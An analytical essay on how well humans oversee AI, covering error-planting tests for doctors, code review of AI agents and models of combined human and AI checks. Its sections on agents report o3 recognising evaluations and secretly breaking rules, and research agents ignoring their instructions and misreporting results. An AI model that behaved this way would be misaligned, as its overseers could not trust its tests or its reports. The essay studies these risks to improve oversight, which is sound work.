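But holding someone accountable is fair only if they could have acted differently. Neely writes that a review step nobody has tested "is a signature", and that the person who signs is left accountable for the machine's mistakes. The operator of Uber's test car pleaded guilty after failing at a job in which her employer had hardly supervised her. If the aim is for someone to answer for the outcome, the manager who chose the system or the company that sold it may be better placed to do so than a doctor with a minute per case.

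The law professor Nicholson Price would use some medical AI with little or no clinician involvement. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes his argument that relying on overstretched clinicians limits access to care, especially where money is short. He wants regulators to see evaluations of how AI performs with minimal oversight, and experts to audit random samples later.

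Audits are good at finding common errors but do little for the individual patient. If experts check 1% of cases, they see about one error in 100, usually after someone has acted on it. Price's proposal is most convincing where the alternative is no doctor at all. Where doctors are available, hospitals could already do what Michigan Law quotes him asking for and monitor how well the human and AI perform together over time.

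### How to test an overseer

A hospital can't use ordinary work to measure how many of an AI's errors a doctor catches, because nobody knows which of the AI's answers were wrong until much later, if ever. Someone therefore has to plant errors. The safe way is to attach wrong AI answers to old cases with known diagnoses, mix these cases into the doctor's list, and remove them before they can affect a patient's care. American airport security already does something similar with baggage screeners, and Neely proposes it for any organisation that counts human review as a control.

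Planted errors should be about as rare as the real system's errors, so if the system is wrong about once in 50 cases, about one test case in 50 should contain an error. In the trial of AI-trained physicians, half of the altered group's cases contained errors. Doctors who meet that many errors may become suspicious, and the test would then measure more alertness than they have on a normal day.

Planting errors at a realistic rate makes the test slow. Estimating a detection rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 planted errors, since 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² = 96. If one case in 50 contains a planted error, that requires 4,800 cases, or 96 working days for a doctor who reviews 50 a day. Ten doctors would finish in two weeks, but their result would be a group average, which could hide a doctor who catches almost nothing. A hospital could plant errors more often and treat the result as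 an upper limit on the share its doctors would catch at the realistic rate.

The planted errors should also resemble the system's real ones, which a hospital can collect from its logs and later diagnoses. Some tests should copy the heart-sound experiment and let the system get worse over several weeks, because catching one wrong answer and noticing an overall decline seem to be different abilities.

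A test of whether doctors catch an AI's mistakes must also count false alarms, the correct answers that the doctor overrules, because a doctor who rejects every suggestion will catch every planted error. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians, describes the aim as trust calibration, which means matching one's scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. In *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), physicians rated the quality of advice on chest X-rays and also made a diagnosis. Collecting both answers shows whether a doctor who made the wrong diagnosis had recognised the advice as bad.

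The formula for errors after oversight shows that oversight reduces errors only if f is less than ed / (1 − e), so that is the pass mark. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the doctor catches 60% of its errors, the limit on false alarms is 0.02 × 0.6 / 0.98, or about 1.2%. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the limit rises to about 12%. The hospital should decide how to weigh the two before it sees the results. By the 3/n rule, reviewing 250 correct answers in a row without a false alarm would show a rate below 1.2%, so the false-alarm half of the test could be finished in a week.

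The doctor needs the same time per case in the test as at work. An editorial published with the study of biased AI, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, warns that the usual time pressure on clinicians is likely to compound errors from automation bias. Suppose an independent check takes four minutes and the rota allows 90 minutes for 50 cases, or 1.8 minutes each. The time margin is then 1.8 − 4 = −2.2 minutes, and the doctor can properly check at most 22 of the 50. A test with unlimited time would not reveal this shortfall. The hospital would have to send the doctor fewer cases, employ more doctors or accept that the rest are not properly checked.

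The last condition is that doctors have real power to refuse. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system, and Article 26 requires overseers with authority, but a doctor may hesitate to use either when doing so would hold up a full waiting room. Testers could arrange a fault that calls for stopping the system during a busy clinic, with extra staff standing by, and record whether the doctor stops it and how long that takes. They can also check the logs for how often managers reversed doctors' refusals. If doctors who often overrule the system get worse appraisals for being slow, they have little authority in practice.

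Stopping the system is safe only if the clinic can carry on without it, so the hospital also has to test its doctors without the AI from time to time and compare the results with those from before the AI was introduced. If their unaided detection has fallen, as it did in Poland, regular sessions without the AI would give them practice and show whether the skill comes back.

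## AI agents that write and change software, and the people who review them

People at software firms now oversee AI much as doctors oversee diagnostic AI. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks without instruction at each step, using tools, for example to run programs. In 2026 agents write most of the code at some firms, while people set the tasks, review the changes and approve the risky steps. These roles matter for safety because the software may run a hospital or a power grid, and a faulty update can reach every user at once.

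Programmers submit their work as a "pull request", a proposed change that colleagues can examine before it becomes part of the program. The work on a change typically divides like this:

| Function | Who performs it |
|---|---|
| Deciding what to build | People |
| Writing the change and running tests on it | Agent |
| First review | Often another AI system |
| Further review and approval | A person, for some changes |
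| Approving risky steps | A person, sometimes a senior one |

Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (The Straits Times, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*).

Firms mostly divide the work this way for speed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a business software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double the number of changes they completed per month within a year. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of its changes to AI. The target counted finished changes, so meeting it did not show whether the agents or their reviewers could fill their roles.

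### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It runs an agent on tasks of different lengths, fits a curve of success against length, and finds the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, called the 50% time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer time horizons.

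The 50% horizon is a good measure of progress because the middle of the curve is the easiest part to estimate, but it is a poor guide to whether an agent can fill a safety-relevant role. At its 50% horizon, an agent fails about half its tasks, and the reviewer doesn't know which ones. If a job consists of ten such tasks and all have to succeed, the agent finishes it about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5¹⁰). At the 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times in five, the chance is about 11%.

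Even 80% is far too low for most work in which a failure can hurt someone. METR's curve is logistic, so each halving of a task's length raises the logarithm of the odds of success by the same amount. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour (both invented). The log-odds rise from 0 to ln 4, or 1.39, over three halvings, which is 0.46 per halving. The same curve then gives the longest task for any success rate:

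| Success rate required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 95% | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The bottom rows are rough, since a few badly designed tasks can distort that end of the curve. But they explain why an agent that can do a day's work may still need someone to check a ten-minute job.

A horizon also doesn't measure how the agent fails. One agent may stop and report that it is stuck, while another with the same horizon submits code that looks right but is wrong. The second is much more dangerous, and only counting the two kinds of failure separately would show the difference.

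Many of the agents' successes also depend on human help. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. If 80% of such tasks succeeded (an invented figure), the agent would have completed fewer than 40% alone. OpenAI's results therefore describe an agent with an attentive helper, and a firm that removes the helper can't rely on them.

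### Two research projects with little help

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents in a wider role, with almost no help. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI usage and additional computing credit to write a paper. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

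The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete manuscripts. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question beforehand about how the agents would do, nine expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, dropped the ambitious ones early and presented weak negative results as findings. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours.

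For anyone assigning roles, the agents' failure to follow instructions may be more worrying than their lack of originality. Both papers exceeded the researchers' page limit. Both agents ignored rules about how long to explore and left more than half of their AI budget unused. One agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's files.

The agents also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft over about 15 rounds of revision and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats rather than changing their approach. The researchers can't tell whether the AI reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper, since it never saw a good one. Instructing the main agent to double-check the work of subordinate agents clearly helped. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results on five occasions, and the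 main agent caught them each time because of this instruction.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Some of the lead researchers also disclose a possible bias, having argued publicly that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely soon. The team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and found most of the same faults. That agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Newer models may do better. The results support giving agents engineering tasks with a clear test of success, and leaving people to choose the questions and judge the answers.

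### More code, the same reviewers

That division works only if people have time to judge. He and colleagues had records from January 2024 to April 2026 covering 802 developers and 196,212 changes at the company with the doubling target.

| Measure | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
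| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. This suggests that each person's capacity for careful review hardly grew, and that reviewers handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

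Quality did not visibly fall, and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same. In the week or two after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. These measures would reveal a sudden collapse in quality, but not a security hole that nobody notices for two years. The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no limit on spending for coding tools, so other firms may gain less output.

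Studies of public projects also find limited review of AI-written changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes to popular open-source projects, though maintainers may have looked at some of these without leaving a comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, people typically reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Only 17% of changes had traces of AI use by the end of the period studied, so the true share was probably higher and some AI-written code must have been counted as human.

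It is less clear whether each AI-written change takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code. He et al. found no difference in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to approval. Both results mean that writing code faster does not by itself make review faster.

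In an invented example, ten reviewers each have an hour a day, or 600 minutes in total, and the team produces 40 changes a day, so each change gets 15 minutes. Agents then double the output to 80 changes while the review hours stay fixed, so each change gets 7.5 minutes. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, the time margin per change falls from 3 minutes to −4.5 minutes.

The reviewers can still check 50 of the 80 changes properly. Suppose one change in 20 has a serious defect, and a proper check catches 60% of these. Before the agents arrived, the 40 daily changes contained two defects, and 0.8 got through. Now the 50 checked changes let through 1.0 and the 30 unchecked ones let through 1.5, for a total of 2.5. Escaped defects have roughly tripled while output has only doubled, although the code is no worse than before. The real increase may be larger, since the median AI-written change at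 He's company had 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others.

Requiring a senior engineer's signature doesn't solve this, because it sends more work to fewer people. As The Straits Times notes, it can also make the engineer what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system fails, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A better remedy is for the firm to decide in advance which changes can skip human review, as He and colleagues recommend. In the example, that would mean finding the 30 least dangerous changes each day.

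### Agents that recognise a test

To make that choice, a firm needs to know how its agents behave when nobody is checking. Tests may not reveal this, because some models can tell when they are being tested. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, reports that the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations.

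However, the models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. The researchers also found that this awareness made covert actions rarer, and that a lack of it made them more common. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the models' awareness of the test.

Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests as tests and breaks a rule in 0.5% of those, but in 5% of the situations it takes for real (all invented figures). Testers would measure a failure rate of 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%, less than a third of the 5% rate in real work. Running more tests wouldn't correct this, because 300 runs without a failure would put an upper bound on the failure rate only for situations that look like the tests.

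People also try harder when they know someone is watching, but testers can hide a test inside a person's ordinary work. Kirgis and colleagues think that hiding a test from capable models is becoming impractical, and told their agents that reviewers would grade the papers. That seems acceptable for a test of ability, since the agents had every reason to do their best, but it is much less acceptable for a test of whether an agent obeys rules.

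In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under evaluation had harmed outside organisations through live connections, so making a test more realistic with such connections can also be dangerous.

### A separate role for AI in each step

Neither the agent nor the reviewer can be trusted with everything, so several researchers have proposed finer ways to divide the work. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) splits an engineering workflow into units and gives each its own AI role and kind of check. Tan applied the method to the structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing, dividing the analysis into 17 units.

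| Arrangement | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces the result, and a fixed program accepts or rejects it | 1 | Code that defines the spar's shape |
| AI produces the result, and a statistically calibrated check accepts or rejects it | 0 | None |
| AI writes a draft, and an authorised person accepts or rejects it | 4 | Pass criteria for the analysis |
| A person makes the judgement, with AI advice | 6 | Interpreting the results |
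| Established software does the work without AI | 6 | Calculating the stresses |
| People do the work without AI | 0 | None |

A short series of questions determines which of these arrangements applies. If established software does the job and AI would add nothing, that software continues to do it. If AI can't usefully contribute or isn't permitted to, people do the work. If AI may advise but not produce the result, a person decides. Otherwise, the arrangement uses a fixed program if there is an approved specification and a reliable checker, a calibrated check if there is enough data, and a person if there is neither.

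Tan set the criteria before the run, and the AI-written code passed all 23 checks of the spar's geometry on the first attempt. Tan had already tested the checking program on 32 cases, including deliberately damaged versions of a good design, and it gave the expected answer every time.

A later step shows why it helps to fix the criteria early. The calculated stress in one part of the spar was 246.5 megapascals, well below the limit of 469, but it had risen by 25.9% when the software divided the spar into smaller elements. The rules allowed a change of only 5%, so the evaluation program did not mark the stress criteria as passed, and the question went to a person. The cause was a local stress peak near the tip, but the rules had anticipated a peak only at the fixed end. Software teams have the same problem when code passes every test because nobody wrote a test for the case that matters.

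Tan also derives a condition under which a unit with an automatic check does at least as well as the old process. Let a be the share of AI results that the check accepts, and q the old process's error rate on those cases. Among accepted results, let η be the share that violate the specification, and γ the share that satisfy it but don't do what the user needs. If the fallback for rejected results is as good as the old process, the share of correct results improves by at least a(q − η − γ), so the condition is that η + γ is at most q.

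Suppose the check accepts 70% of changes, η is 1% and γ is 1.5%. If people make errors on 3% of the accepted changes, the gain is at least 0.7 × (3 − 1 − 1.5) = 0.35 percentage points. But the check may accept mainly easy changes, on which people err only 1% of the time. The formula then guarantees only that the result is no more than 1.05 points worse. A firm that compares its agents with people's average error rate could easily miss this possible loss.

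The evidence for the framework is thin. Tan ran the workflow once, acted as the human judge and had no ordinary analysis to compare it with. The case shows that someone can carry out the method, but Tan does not claim that the method makes the whole workflow safer. The case also comes from structural engineering, where good checking programs are easier to find than in much of software.

### Does AI add a safeguard or weaken one?

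*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) argues for measuring the whole system rather than the AI alone. It responds to a test of laboratory safety that judged AI models unfit for use because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour's measure is how much safer the laboratory becomes when a fallible AI system checks a fallible person. If the person catches 80% of hazards, the AI catches 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so together they catch 94%.

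Measuring the pair is the right aim, and it resembles what the NRC requires of a control room. But the 94%, like the invented one in 10,000 for Buncefield, holds only if the two fail independently. If the AI misses everything the person misses, the pair catches only 80%. The person may also become less careful once the AI is there. With this AI, the person's catch rate could fall from 80% to 33% before the pair caught less than the person used to catch alone. Radpour acknowledges the risk of complacency, but offers only studies from other fields, mainly medicine, and calculations with assumed accuracies.

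Independence is even harder to assume when an agent writes the code and another AI system reviews it. Tan cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, especially among larger and more accurate models. Radpour's calculation also treats the AI as an extra check, but at He's company, AI review partly replaced human review.

In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues nearly the opposite about safety analysis, the work of listing what could go wrong with a system. When an AI system writes the first draft, the reviewer tends to look for the kinds of hazard already on the list. Reviewers spend most of their time checking the draft and doubt any hazard that only they noticed, and managers who saw the draft appear in minutes give them less time.

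In Siddique's model, a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. Multiplying their miss rates, as Radpour does, suggests that together they would find 95%. Siddique's model instead multiplies the reviewer's ability to find what the AI missed by 0.8 for the narrower view, 0.3 for the time spent on checking, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for the shorter schedule, which leaves about 10% of it. The reviewer then finds only about 9% (0.10 × 85%) of the hazards that the AI missed, and the total comes to 68%, well below the person alone. The two papers therefore differ almost entirely in how much they assume the AI's draft changes what the person does.

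Siddique states that none of the paper's four numbers was measured. One of the paper's comparisons is also uneven. The 88% for people and AI working separately before combining their lists assumes three analysts, while the 68% assumes one. With one analyst in both cases, the model gives 84% and 68%, so the order of the two stays the same, but separate work no longer beats the person alone.

The highest-scoring arrangement, at 90%, has the person write a list first and the AI add to it. The heart-sound experiment is a reason for caution, because physicians who judged before seeing the AI's answer did no better than those who judged after.

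Siddique thinks software is easier to evaluate than safety analysis because tests either pass or fail. Tests do make it easier to evaluate what a change does, but a reviewer also has to notice what it leaves out, such as a check on who may delete a patient's record. The agent's code draws attention to the lines that exist, so the narrowing effect could plausibly occur in code review too.

A large software firm could test whether reviewers catch more errors when they write down the likely risks before seeing the agent's code. It could randomly assign each change to a reviewer who does this or to one who sees the code first, and compare how many planted errors each group catches. About 170 planted errors per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 45% to 60%. If one change in 50 contained a planted error, the trial would need about 17,000 changes, which He's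 company produced in less than three months on average.
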